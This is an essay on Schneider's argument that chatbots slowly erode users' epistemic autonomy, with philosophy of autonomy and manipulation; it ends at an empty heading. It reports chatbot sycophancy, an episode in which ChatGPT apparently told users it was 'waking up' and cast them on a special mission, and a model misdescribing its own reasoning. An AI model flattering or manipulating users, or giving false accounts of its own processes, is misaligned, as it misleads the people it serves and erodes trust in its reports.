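# Gradual AI influence on human agency and flourishing: the boiling frog argument and its critics

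## The argument and its five premises

The boiling frog argument holds that online platforms and AI chatbots can seriously harm people's ability to think and choose for themselves through many small influences, none of which looks alarming at the time. It is named after an old story in which a frog tries to escape scalding water but stays in tepid water as it slowly heats, and dies. The story is false, since real frogs jump out as the water heats. The philosopher Susan Schneider gave the argument its best-known form in *Chatbot Epistemology*, an article published in the journal *Social Epistemology* in June 2025. Her concern begins with epistemology, the study of knowledge and of what makes beliefs well founded, and extends to autonomy, which a person has when she governs her life by her own values and reasons.

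A student might open a ChatGPT account in her first term at university to tidy up emails and summarize articles she has half read. This saves her an hour here and there. In her second year she asks for an outline before starting an essay, because the last few outlines were better than hers. A little later she asks for a draft, which she edits. By her third year she asks the chatbot before forming her own view, and not only about coursework. She also asks what to make of a news story, whether a friend's message was rude, and what to write back. She never decides to hand over her judgment, and each step is sensible given how well the previous one went.

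This student is fictional, but *GenAI and Creeping Cognitive Displacement Syndrome* (EDUCAUSE Review, 2026), written by a teacher, describes much the same drift among real students. The teacher reports that over three years many of them went from reasonable use of AI as a writing assistant to something closer to dependence, so gradually that they did not notice. This is one teacher's impression, without measurements, and a story like this does not show harm. People who gave up long division lost a skill but, on most views, nothing that mattered much. Anyone who thinks the student has lost something more important needs to explain what it is, how much of it has gone, and why she did not stop.

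### Chatbots, recommender systems and sycophancy

A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that answers in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, which is a network of numerical units. Training on an enormous body of text adjusts the connections between the units until the network predicts well which words come next. The developer then uses people's ratings to tune the model to produce more of the kind of answer the raters liked. Many chatbots also store notes on past conversations and use them in later ones.

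A recommender system is software that chooses which posts, videos or products a user sees, as in the feeds of TikTok and Facebook. It typically estimates how likely the user is to watch, click on or answer each item, and puts the most likely ones near the top. Platforms earn more the longer people stay, so material that provokes strong emotions tends to do well.

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the cost of accuracy. The tuning step contributes to it because raters often prefer answers that match what they already think. Schneider cites an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, asked five models for feedback on arguments, mathematics and poems. They phrased the request neutrally in one version and included the user's opinion of the piece in another. Feedback on the same piece was warmer when the user claimed to like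 it.

### The factors

Schneider wants to persuade her readers that a severe problem arises from several things acting together. She lists eight:

- Chatbots make things up, reproduce the biases of their training text, and work in ways that even their makers can explain only in outline.
- Beliefs that rest on a chatbot's answers generally lack epistemic justification, which is what makes a belief well founded and not merely true by luck.
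- An update changes the model, often under the same name, so a user with good reason to trust it in March may have none in June.
- Privacy regulation is weak and ineffective.
- People trust "digital companions" as they would trust a friend, and carry that trust over to whatever the companion tells them.
- Companies use techniques from psychology and neuroscience to keep users hooked.
- Chatbots pick up a user's personality and adapt their language to it, which gives the user the sense of a unique shared inquiry.
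- Models show emergent behaviour, meaning abilities or habits that appear unexpectedly as the systems grow or change.

Some of these claims are more dated than others. Schneider deals mainly with the models available in August 2024, with some additions up to the spring of 2025. Her reports of fabricated citations and failures to explain an answer therefore describe models that are now several generations old. Her points about trust, personal data and the business of holding attention depend much less on which model is current.

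She bases her account of attention on social media. She argues that feeds with a rapid stream of upsetting material engage brain networks for emotional and reward-based learning at the expense of the networks people use for deliberation. What people learn this way is vivid and lasting, and it tends to confirm what they already believed. A chatbot could use the same techniques, with the advantage of a long private conversation. Her evidence is indirect, because the studies she cites on emotional memory, published from 1997 to 2006, concern how people remember emotional material in general. They give a reason to expect an effect from feeds, and a weaker reason to expect one from chatbots, but they don't measure either effect.

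A case from early 2025 best shows the factors working together. For about a month, ChatGPT apparently produced messages in some conversations claiming that it was "waking up" and suggesting that the user contact experts and convince them it was conscious. Dozens of people sent transcripts to Schneider and other researchers. In the ones she received, the chatbot matched the user's quirks and enthusiasm, treated the user as a collaborator with a special mission, and escalated the story as the conversation went on. Nobody seems to have planned this. The case combined unexpected behaviour, adaptive language and misplaced trust, and it led people to email researchers. Because the sample includes only people who wrote in, it shows that such conversations happen, but not how common they are or how long the effect on the user lasts.

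### Privacy and resignation

In the argument, lost privacy matters mainly because it can make an AI system more persuasive. A company does not change someone's beliefs merely by knowing how she votes. But a user who talks freely reveals her tastes, fears and opinions, and the system can infer more from her word choice and the themes she returns to. It can then use this profile to tailor its replies to her.

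Schneider tried part of this on herself. In February 2025 she asked ChatGPT to tell her about herself, and it produced results for several standard personality tests it had never given her, which she judged accurate. She also discovered that it kept a user profile with details of her personal life and political views. When she asked how it had reached its results, the chatbot replied that it tracked patterns in her writing and used them to guide their exchanges. That explanation deserves some suspicion, because elsewhere in the same article she reports an Anthropic study in which a model's account of how it had done a sum did not match the steps it had taken. She could read the profile itself, however, and a 2024 study by Derner and colleagues separately suggests that ChatGPT can work out personality test results from chats.

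She thinks such a profile could lead to harm in two ways. First, hackers could steal it, or an AI agent could accidentally release it while carrying out a task, and someone malicious could then combine it with public directories and social media accounts. Second, an unscrupulous platform could use what it knows about a person's character to encourage them to adopt extreme views, vote a certain way or even commit violence. She adds that she is not accusing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of intending to do this.

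Schneider cites a database of more than 3,000 incidents in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, 61% of which involved some violation of privacy. This figure is a share of recorded incidents, so it doesn't measure how likely a given conversation is to leak. It also covers all kinds of AI and includes security flaws, help with identity theft and lawsuits over intellectual property. Language models pose a risk of their own because they can memorize passages of training text and later reproduce them. Samsung feared this would happen after an employee put confidential code into ChatGPT.

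Schneider describes two groups of people who put up with it. Some have shared their lives on social media for years and are not much concerned. Others do care, but they need certain programs for work, face user agreements too long and opaque to be useful, and read about one data breach after another. They conclude that nothing they do will make a difference and carry on. In both cases, Schneider writes, "the slow boil is fueled".

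The resigned users don't fit the metaphor well, because they have noticed that the water is warm. They stay because they have no practical way to leave, and faster change would not obviously have helped them. If many people are in this position, slowness explains less than the frog story suggests, and warning people will achieve little. This is consistent with the remedies Schneider proposes, which fall mostly on companies and governments: external safety boards with access to the models, user agreements that spell out what the company collects, and a specific request for consent before a platform stores anyone's personality profile.

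### The argument in five premises

Schneider does not set her argument out in numbered steps. To set it out that way takes some additions, since a few of the steps are only implicit in what she writes:

1. Platforms and chatbots each reduce a person's epistemic autonomy a little. (The small-loss premise. Epistemic autonomy is forming and revising one's beliefs through one's own competent judgment, including judgment about whom to trust.)
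2. These small losses add up or compound; they do not cancel out or fade. (The accumulation premise.)
3. The change is too slow for people or societies to notice and correct in time. (The detection premise.)
4. The total loss does serious damage to agency, the capacity to form aims and act on them effectively, and to flourishing, a life that goes well for the person who lives it. (The seriousness premise.)
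5. The loss goes beyond what earlier media, institutions and other people already caused. (The novelty premise.)

Therefore platforms and chatbots will do serious and new damage to human agency and flourishing before people react.

Schneider expects the conclusion to come true "if little or nothing is done", and she denies that it is inevitable.

The argument depends on each premise. If the accumulation premise is false, the many small losses don't add up to a large one. If the detection premise is false, this is an ordinary social problem that people will deal with once it gets bad enough. If the seriousness premise is false, the loss is real but may be worth accepting. If the novelty premise is false, the harm could still be grave, but the argument would apply to influence in general, including that of newspapers, churches and neighbours, and there would be no particular reason to single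 out chatbots.

The premises also call for different evidence, and it is easy to offer support for one as if it were support for another.

The small-loss premise is the easiest to test. Researchers can assign some people to use a chatbot or a feed and others to do without, then see whether the users check claims less, give poorer reasons for what they believe, or accept more falsehoods. Choosing the right comparison is harder. Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that any verdict on chatbots must answer the question "Compared to what?" A student working late may otherwise use a search engine, ask a confident flatmate or get no answer at all, and will seldom think the question through carefully. Philipp Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, shows why the baseline matters. People who face complex decisions without AI help risk being overwhelmed and so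 losing agency, while people who accept the help risk losing autonomy by letting someone else arrange their choices. A study that found no loss, or a gain, relative to a realistic alternative would count against the premise. So would evidence that users trust chatbots selectively and well, because good judgment about whom to trust is part of epistemic autonomy.

Establishing the accumulation premise requires measuring the same people repeatedly over months or years, and ideally testing what happens when they stop using AI. No number of one-session experiments can do this. Losses that grow with use and persist after it stops would support the premise, while losses that level off, fade within weeks or counteract one another would defeat it. For example, a student who catches a chatbot inventing a source may check the next ten answers more carefully, in which case one of Schneider's factors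 partly undoes another. A mechanism that explains how losses accumulate would also help the premise, and an earlier, related argument offers one. In *A Talking Cure for Autonomy Traps*, Regina Rini (2023) argues that chatbots defer to their users in a way that weakens self-control. If that is right, each loss could leave a person less able to resist the next, and losses would compound. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's notion of accumulative risk, in which lesser AI harms build up to a catastrophe, is a similar idea applied to whole societies.

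To test the detection premise, researchers could compare people's estimates of their own reliance with a record of it, and examine how quickly institutions have responded to slow harms in the past. The students described in EDUCAUSE Review missed the change, but their teacher noticed it. A society needs only some observers to notice, provided that others listen to them and can act, so users' failure to notice is weak support for the premise by itself. Evidence that warnings go unheeded, or that people who want to cut back cannot, would be stronger.

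Measurement alone will not settle the seriousness premise. If a ten-year study found that heavy users write markedly worse essays unaided, the seriousness of that finding would depend on what unaided writing is for and what the users did with the time they saved. Evidence about decisions people later regret, or aims they gave up, would be more directly relevant than test scores. Evidence that television or partisan newspapers had effects of similar size would count against the novelty premise, as would signs that chatbots mostly displace influences that were just as bad.

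### How far Schneider's case reaches

Most of the article's ten sections describe one of the factors or its background. They support the small-loss premise, but mostly by pointing to defects in the systems and things that could happen. Schneider writes that a chatbot could "in principle" manipulate what a user believes, but she offers no measurement of users' autonomy before and after they use one. Still, the article gives a thorough list of ways someone could lose a little independence of judgment, and several are hard to dispute.

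She offers much less on accumulation. She writes in the abstract that the factors will diminish autonomy "over time", but in the body of the article she mainly argues that there are many of them. Many causes can act at once without producing losses that build up over years. A person might face all eight factors every day, become slightly less independent over a few months, and then stay at that level.

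A few of Schneider's remarks do concern growth. In the conclusion she suggests that people who leave creative and analytical work to AI may exercise those abilities less, and that unused connections in the brain may weaken. She cites nothing for the claim about the brain. She also fears a vicious circle in which chatbots fill the internet with distorted information and later models train on it. That process does compound, but it primarily degrades the models. She also describes escalation within long conversations, as in the "waking up" episode, which runs over hours or weeks. None of this is evidence that a typical user's losses persist and add up over years.

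Schneider's support for the detection premise is scattered. She says people fail to detect the slow boil partly because friendship with a chatbot encourages trust and dependence. She suspects that companies would rather users did not know about the defects. She also observes that younger people may not remember a time before smartphones and social media, and so would have nothing to compare their situation with. This is perhaps her most promising point about slowness, but she gives it only a few sentences.

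She mostly takes seriousness for granted. Her material gives mixed support for novelty. She uses the similarity between chatbots and social media to make manipulation credible, and the more alike they are, the less chatbots add that is new. But she also points to things that earlier media lacked. Human relationships don't usually provide a companion who never grows bored, is always available and remembers every conversation. A single widely used chatbot also applies one hidden standard of what is relevant to all its users, whereas people who make up their own minds at least make different mistakes from one another.

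### The published replies

The Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective (2025), an online journal that carries responses to scholarly articles, published two replies that autumn. Steven Gubka's "Frogs or Sleepwalkers? Sycophants or Props?" opens by separating two threats in Schneider's account. One is to knowledge, as when a chatbot gives its users unreliable information, and the other is to freedom from manipulation, as when it gives them incentives to act against their own interests. The distinction is useful because more accurate models would ease the first threat but might make the second worse, since people stop checking a source that is nearly always right.

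Eric Berg's "From Grok to Grokipedia" takes its title from the chatbot and AI-written encyclopedia of Elon Musk's company xAI. Berg regards Schneider's article as the start of a much larger conversation and wants to extend it to a subject she mentions only briefly, how bad actors and propagandists use these technologies to shape users' view of the world. She remarks that an authoritarian regime or an irresponsible company could build a model that follows an ideological line.

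Berg's addition strengthens the argument by making accumulation more likely. Stray influences from many sources may cancel out, but a propagandist pushes the same way every time. The addition also changes the detection premise. A propagandist has a motive to keep each step small, but journalists and regulators can look for the author of a campaign, which they cannot do when nobody intended the drift.

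Both replies come from people with ties to Schneider. She thanks both men in her acknowledgments, and Gubka is her co-author, with Mindt, on *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing*, which was listed in early 2025. The Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective's feed shows no rejoinder from her up to early February 2026.

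## What autonomy, agency and flourishing are

Whether someone has lost her autonomy through many small influences depends partly on what autonomy is. Philosophers disagree about that, and their disagreements matter more for slow change than for sudden change.

Ines finishes her architecture degree at 24. She wants to design public housing and supports rent control. For three years she talks most things over with a chatbot, including job applications, awkward colleagues and the news. Its career advice slightly favours secure, well-paid jobs, because the people who rated its answers during training preferred such advice. When she asks about housing, it says high rents come from a shortage of homes and seldom mentions research that favours rent control. Nobody planned either bias. At 27 she designs offices for a commercial developer and thinks rent control is a mistake. She can't point to a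 conversation that changed her mind. She likes her job and says she has grown up. When a friend sends her a study in favour of rent control, she asks the chatbot what is wrong with the study.

Ines has kept her freedom, since she could have taken another job at any point. Her agency may even have grown, because she now writes stronger applications and more often gets what she aims for. If she has lost something, it is autonomy. John Christman's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), says that freedom concerns a person's ability to act without constraint, while autonomy concerns whether the desires and values behind her actions are independent and authentically hers. Most theories of autonomy therefore require both competence (she can reason, control herself and avoid systematic self-deception) and authenticity.

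Christman also separates basic autonomy, the minimal status of a responsible adult, from ideal autonomy, which perhaps nobody fully achieves. Ines has the basic kind, since she can sign a contract and is to blame if she breaks it. The boiling frog argument is plausible only as a claim about how far people fall short of the ideal, or about particular parts of their lives. A smoker, for example, may govern herself in everything except smoking.

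### Approving of one's own desires

Harry Frankfurt's influential account starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to be rid of the craving. For Frankfurt, a person acts autonomously when the desires that move her are the ones she wants to move her, and she identifies with them wholeheartedly. An addict who acts on his craving is therefore autonomous if he has no objection to it, but not if he hates it. Gerald Dworkin's 1988 version defines autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's immediate desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order values.

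Ines passes easily. At 24 she wanted public housing to matter to her, at 27 she is glad that it matters less, and on a strict version of the view it is irrelevant how she changed. The slowness of the change even helps her pass. If it had been sudden, she would have had new desires but old standards, and she would have felt the conflict. Because it was gradual, her standards had time to change too, so she may have approved of what she wanted every day for those three years. Anyone who thinks the drift harmed her autonomy needs a different account of autonomy.

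A person's approval of a desire may not show that the desire is her own. A hypnotist could implant a desire together with wholehearted approval of it. Marilyn Friedman describes a woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she didn't have such disobedient feelings. She approves of her obedience, though her reluctance looks more like her own. If Ines feels an unwelcome pang when she passes a half-built council estate, the pang may likewise be a better guide than her settled opinion of it. Dworkin therefore required that a person's reflection be free of hypnosis, subliminal influence, manipulation and the like. But, as Colburn (2011) points out in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Dworkin admitted that he had no general account of what belongs on that list.

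### The history of a desire

In Christman's own theory, a desire's history affects whether it is authentic. In his 1991 version, a desire is authentic if the person did not resist its development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. In his 2009 version, the desire is authentic if reflecting on how she came to have it would not alienate her from it, meaning that she would neither judge it negatively nor recoil from it.

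The earlier version is ambiguous about gradual change, because "attending to the process" could mean attending to each step or to the whole path, and the two readings give opposite verdicts. At 24 Ines would have accepted each step, because each was a tip about her CV or a sensible paragraph on planning law, but she would have been appalled if someone had shown her the whole path in advance. In the later version the judge is Ines at 27, who will probably read through her old conversations without objecting. She might object if she noticed the same tilt in two hundred answers. Unlike parents and schools, chatbots often leave a written record of what they said, so someone could actually carry out Christman's test.

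Paul Benson objects that the test is too easy to pass when an influence has gone deep. He describes an 18-year-old student, successful and well liked, who feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look" and spends a great deal of time and money on it. The fashion industry's norms are so ingrained in her that she would not have resisted them even if she had watched them take hold, and she therefore passes the test. Defenders of historical accounts reply that the reflection itself must be free of distorting influences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), however, it is very hard to say which influences distort without already assuming what autonomy is.

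### Responding to reasons

A third group of philosophers care more about whether a person can still respond to reasons for and against a motive than about where it came from. Susan Wolf imagines JoJo, the son of a sadistic tyrant, who grows up sharing his father's values and wholeheartedly approves of his own cruelty. Wolf thinks he is not free, because his upbringing has undermined his ability to tell right from wrong. A weaker version of this view requires only that a person can work out what follows from her beliefs and desires and adjust them accordingly, even if she starts from false beliefs.

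On this account, Ines may govern her career but not her politics. She governs her career, even though she drifted into it, if she can list what is good and bad about her job and would leave if the firm began to cut corners on fire safety. Her politics look worse because she asks for a rebuttal of the study before she has weighed it. If she does this every time, no evidence for rent control can change her mind. The fault would be the same if she had drifted toward supporting rent control and asked for a rebuttal of every study against it.

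Some philosophers deny that poor responsiveness to evidence destroys self-government. Othello is too jealous to take in the evidence that his wife is faithful, yet murdering her is his own act. People also avoided unwelcome studies long before chatbots existed. We could say the chatbot made Ines less responsive only if we knew that she used to read such studies with an open mind, which many 24-year-olds do not.

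### Autonomy and other people

Feminist philosophers, among them Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, developed relational accounts of autonomy. They reject the idea that an autonomous person is self-sufficient, since people learn to govern themselves with the help of parents, teachers and friends. Some treat relationships only as causes that strengthen or stunt autonomy, while others make social conditions part of its definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* discusses Thomas Hill's much-debated example of the Deferential Wife, who wears what her husband likes, moves to a new city for his job and tends not to form interests of her own. She does this wholeheartedly, so she passes Frankfurt's test. Many relational theorists think she nevertheless lacks autonomy, and several would say this is because she lacks self-respect or trust in her own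 judgment.

That explanation suits slow change well, because a person can gradually lose self-trust while her opinions stay the same. If Ines argued with her tutors at 24 but at 27 won't send an email until the chatbot has approved it, she has lost some autonomy even if she still supports rent control. Andrea Westlund adds that an autonomous person is answerable to others for her commitments. Ines can defend her career to her old friends, but on rent control she can only repeat a defence she asked the chatbot for.

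The same reasoning can favour chatbots. Christman (2025), in *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, mentions Joel Anderson's idea that people need social "scaffolding", including technology, to become and stay autonomous. A shy graduate who uses a chatbot to rehearse a difficult conversation with her boss may trust herself more after she has had it.

Relational accounts can make paternalism easier to justify. Respect for autonomy is the usual barrier to interfering with adults for their own good, but a theorist who includes self-respect or good social conditions in the definition of autonomy must say that some contented adults lack it. Serene Khader argues in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020) that socially demanding accounts lead to perverse conclusions, both as an ideal of character and as a limit on paternalism. Uma Narayan prefers a thin standard, on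 which any normal adult chooses autonomously unless she has a serious impairment or someone coerces her outright. By that standard, Ines is autonomous, as is almost everyone who uses a chatbot, and the small-loss premise is false of them where their choices are concerned.

### Epistemic autonomy

Ines's view of rent control is a belief, and autonomy in forming beliefs, called epistemic autonomy, raises the question of how much a person can rely on others. In 2006, Elizabeth Fricker described the wholly autonomous knower as someone who relies on nobody else's word. Such a person could not know her own date of birth. In *The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy*, Jonathan Matheson agrees that such a life would be defective but denies that being epistemically autonomous means living that way. Linda Zagzebski offers a better model, in which a person governs her beliefs by reflecting on them conscientiously.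 She may well conclude that a dermatologist can judge a rash better than she can, and defer. Carter and Levy, in *How We Govern Our Minds Through Others*, go further and argue that the kind of epistemic autonomy worth having requires dependence on other people and on tools.

Asking a chatbot about housing does not by itself show that Ines has lost autonomy. Matheson (2022) argues in *Why Think for Yourself?* that autonomy is in tension with the love of truth, because a serious inquirer takes the best available route to an answer, which is typically not working it out herself. If the chatbot gives better answers about housing economics than Ines could reach alone, she has a good reason to consult it. The problem is that she trusts it on rent control because it was good at cover letters, and has never checked whether it covers housing fairly.

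In an earlier book, J. Adam Carter argues that knowledge requires autonomy. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Autonomous knowledge* reports his example of Ann and Beth, whose psychology is identical. Both believe that Tiro was Cicero's scribe, but Ann read it in a book and scientists brainwashed Beth into believing it. Carter concludes that only Ann knows it, because autonomous belief needs a history free of compulsion. Nobody compelled Ines, who could have looked elsewhere on any evening in those three years. A long series of mild and resistible influences therefore seems to satisfy Carter's condition, and critics of chatbots will need a stricter one.

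Mark Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, defines epistemic agency as the control people have over how they form and revise their beliefs. He borrows the example of Claire, a white woman who grew up among racists and believes that white people are superior, but wants to stop believing it after learning that science doesn't support it. AI could hinder her in three ways. A propagandist could use it to profile her and send her racist material. Search engines and feeds could keep her in a bubble where she meets few other views. Or AI could make statistics so readily available that she sees a correlation between skin colour and success and takes it as support for her belief, although it shows nothing about causes.

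All of this makes it harder for Claire to change her mind, though she still can, because forming a new belief takes research and reflection that keeping the old one doesn't. Coeckelbergh compares the effect to a supermarket that displays organic food prominently but leaves customers free to buy anything else.

Coeckelbergh's case is a thought experiment about beliefs that stay the same, whereas Ines's belief changed. His point about effort still applies to her, because she can get another argument against rent control by asking one question, but to get a good argument for it she has to find a paper and read it. If small differences like this all favor the same side for years, a person who always makes a reasonable effort can end up with very different beliefs from those an even-handed source would have led her to. Coeckelbergh does not measure how large the differences are. A belief that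 is hard to change is also not always bad. Once Claire accepts that people are equal, we hope she will be slow to revise that belief. He allows for this by tying the problem to Claire's own wish to change, which Ines does not share.

### When the changed person approves

Ines approves of who she has become, but if her values shifted along with everything else, her approval comes from the process in question and can't show that nothing went wrong. The same is true of the approval of a woman who is glad she was educated. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* points out that nobody creates her values from nothing, and that if autonomy required this, nobody would be autonomous. The problem is to explain how Ines differs from the educated woman, if she does.

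Philosophers have studied a similar problem, which they call adaptive preferences. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), took the idea from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. A utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants must say that the fox loses nothing when someone keeps the grapes from him. Elster replied that the fox stopped wanting the grapes only because he couldn't have them, so his preferences can't justify keeping them from him. Some of the resigned users Schneider describes, who can't protect their privacy and carry on anyway, may develop adaptive preferences if they stop minding. Jobs in public housing were within Ines's reach throughout, so her case is not strictly one of adaptation, but philosophers' tests for adaptation still apply to it.

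Colburn's test concerns covert influence, which explains a person's commitment only as long as she doesn't know that it does. He gives the example of a cinema that flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. The audience members want ice cream and think they want it because it is nice. Once they learn about the frames, they must either find another reason for wanting it or regard the desire as foreign to them. Influence that merely goes unnoticed is harmless on this view, just as it is harmless that people rarely notice why they are hungry or sleepy.

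People usually don't notice slow influence, but it need not be covert, and the test again gives different results for the two parts of Ines's drift. She says she took the job for the salary and the interesting buildings, and those reasons still hold after she learns that the chatbot leaned towards secure work. She opposes rent control because she thinks she has looked at both sides, so learning that she mostly saw one undermines her reason. The test also treats ordinary education fairly, because a good teacher's methods still work when she tells her students exactly what she is doing.

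Elster offered another way to tell adaptation from learning. What people learn tends to last, while adaptive preferences often reverse when circumstances change, as when someone prefers the city while living there and the country after moving. This complicates the accumulation premise, because lasting changes look more like learning by Elster's criterion. But successful indoctrination also lasts, so persistence alone doesn't show that a change came from learning.

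Martha Nussbaum, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, thinks no test of this procedural kind is enough. People are usually better off giving up hopes they can't fulfil, such as a child's wish to fly like a bird or Nussbaum's own wish to be the best opera singer in the world, even though the process is just like the fox's. She contrasts these cases with those of women she met in India. Vasanti stayed for years with a violent husband and thought abuse was part of a woman's lot. Women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water, yet did not consider themselves malnourished until a government programme reached them. Nussbaum also cites a 1944 survey near Calcutta, discussed by the economist Amartya Sen, in which 45.6% of widowers described their health as ill or indifferent, compared with 2.5% of widows, although the widows as a group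 were worse off. She argues that these adjustments are bad because the women had stopped expecting things that every human being has a right to.

On Nussbaum's view, a critic must therefore say which goods are central and show that the change deprived the person of one. Public housing and office design are both decent careers, so Ines's move resembles Nussbaum's loss of her operatic ambitions. Losing Ines's ability to reason about her own life would be different, because Nussbaum counts practical reason among the central goods.

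Nussbaum gives people's desires a limited role. She thinks it matters that the women of Andhra Pradesh were happy with the changes and would not have gone back. This test is much weaker for chatbots, because a contented heavy user may also refuse to go back to living without one. A preference for having the chatbot would mean more coming from someone who had spent six months without it and remembered both ways of living.

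Non-philosophers seem less troubled by adaptation than many theorists. A survey reported in *Adaptive Preferences* asked members of the public about a woman who endures domestic violence, and those who thought she had adapted tended to see her attitude as rational, free and true to herself. If people judge even her attitude this way, few will think Ines has lost her autonomy by changing jobs.

### How much autonomy matters to a good life

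Ines could lose some autonomy and still flourish. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and little suffering, and they value autonomy as a means to that. Ines is happier at 27 than she was at 24, so a hedonist would say she is better off. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that people who adapt to their circumstances can feel better off than those circumstances warrant, but a strict hedonist will answer that the feeling is what counts. Persuading him would take evidence that heavy AI users end up lonely, anxious or bored.

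Desire-satisfaction theorists think that people do well when they get what they want. If only Ines's present wants count, slow change doesn't make her worse off as long as her wants change with her circumstances. If the wants she had at 24 count equally, every change of mind is partly a loss, even those she made after careful thought. Many defenders of the theory count only the wants a person would have if she were well informed. An informed Ines might still choose the developer, but she might also want to hear the other side of the argument about rents, which the chatbot rarely gave her.

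On objective-list theories, some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Friendship and knowledge are usually on the list, and autonomy often is. Aristotelian theories explain such goods as the development and use of human powers. John Stuart Mill came close to this when he called autonomy "one of the elements of well-being" and argued that mental powers, like physical ones, grow only with use. On these theories, Ines can be worse off without feeling it, though other goods, such as a secure income and more time with friends, may outweigh the loss. Sarah Buss also questions how valuable reflective autonomy is, since people who act on a whim sometimes express their deepest concerns better than people who stop to examine their motives.

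Under all three theories it is hard to show that Ines's change of career harmed her. Only an objective-list theorist will count a weaker ability to weigh evidence as bad in itself, but hedonists and desire theorists also have reason to worry about it, because over forty years someone who can't take in unwelcome evidence will probably make worse choices about her health, her money and the people she trusts. The seriousness premise is therefore much easier to defend as a claim about lost abilities than about altered values. A study would strongly support the premise if it found that chatbot users had become worse at changing their minds for good reasons, but would add little support if it found only that their politics had moved five points in some direction.

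## When influence counts as manipulation

Nobody threatened Ines or lied to her, and nobody set out to change her politics. A critic may still say that her chatbot manipulated her. If it did, that would help explain how she could lose autonomy while approving of every step, because manipulation works by bypassing or misusing a person's reasoning. But philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and their standard examples involve one person influencing another with a definite aim.

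### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, imagine a car dealership manager who wants her sales staff to work longer hours. She can point out that customers shop late on summer evenings, so staying will earn them more commission, or she can offer overtime pay. Either way she is persuading them, because they can see what she is doing and may decide that the money isn't worth it. If she threatens to sack anyone who leaves early, she coerces them by removing every acceptable alternative. They still understand their situation and can say afterwards that they had no choice. If she makes the same threat without the power to sack anyone, she manipulates them, because although they know she is influencing them, they are wrong about how.

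Influence can fall between persuasion and coercion without being manipulation. Someone who dresses smartly for a date, for example, neither gives the other person reasons nor takes away their options. *The Rise of Digital Manipulation* gives the example of a mental health assistant that appeals to social stereotypes to influence its patients. The assistant does neither of those things either, but that alone doesn't show that it manipulates them.

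### Four definitions

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, which a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Influence counts as hidden even if only its purpose is hidden. For example, frightening pictures on cigarette packets don't manipulate smokers, because smokers understand roughly why the pictures are there. But if smokers learned that the alcohol industry had bribed officials to put the pictures there so that they would take up drinking, they would rightly feel manipulated.

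Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects that some manipulation is visible. Janice plans a trip to New York, which her father considers dangerous. Over a weekend he tells her repeatedly that he and her mother will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. In another of Klenk's cases, a worker who wants a promotion drinks in front of his rival, a recovering alcoholic, and keeps offering her drinks until she relapses. He doesn't hide his aim. Susser and colleagues reply that such pressure is coercion if the target can't resist it, and that if she can, she has simply acted on a bad reason and the decision is hers. Their reply is consistent, but it means open nagging and emotional blackmail are never manipulation, which is hard to reconcile with how people use the word.

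According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that to manipulate someone is to try to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and a pattern of attention if it dwells on something that hardly matters to the choice, and Iago causes all three failures in Othello.

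Susser and colleagues test Noggle's definition with two cases about drinking. In the first, your friends know that you love martinis but shouldn't drink, and they openly tempt you with the best ones. This gives you a desire you have reason not to have, but you know what they are doing, so Susser and colleagues deny that it is manipulation. In the second, your friends secretly agree to post articles about the calories in alcohol where you will see them. The articles are true and you make a better decision, but you would feel manipulated if you found out. Noggle's 2025 theory deals with the first case by treating manipulation as influence that induces a mistake, including acting against one's own better judgment. The second case is still a problem for his theory, since you don't seem to have made a mistake.

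Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Subliminal advertising is a clear case, a road sign warning of deer is clearly not one, and a vivid sales pitch for a mortgage is on the border. Sunstein gives a counterexample in a footnote. People's attraction to certain foods, or to each other, is properly automatic, so they have no need to deliberate about it, but a friend who changed it with vivid pictures might still be manipulating them.

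Susser and colleagues object that the word "sufficiently" in Sunstein's definition depends on a moral judgment. If the police are justified in tricking a kidnapper, they have presumably engaged his reflection as much as they ought to, and so haven't manipulated him, which seems wrong. Sunstein's draft had already answered that the word refers to how much reflection takes place, not whether the trick is justified. He still has to say how much reflection is enough.

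Klenk thinks the distinguishing feature of manipulators is carelessness. They influence people without caring whether their method reveals reasons to do, think or feel what the manipulators want. In later work, including *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk prefers the word "indifference", because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan meticulously. Someone who shares fake news to show which group they belong to fits the definition well, since they aren't trying to inform anyone.

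The definition may cover too much. A candidate who wears a good suit to an interview picks it because it impresses the panel, who learn little from a suit worn once about what she is normally like. Few people would accuse her of manipulation. Klenk could answer that she manipulates the panel slightly and harmlessly. Shlomo Cohen accepts this kind of conclusion in a 2025 book that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. He thinks manipulation has no strict definition, comes in degrees and isn't typically bad, since people constantly use it to smooth over awkwardness. On this view, a critic who shows that a chatbot manipulates its users must still show that it does something wrong.

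### Manipulation without a manipulator

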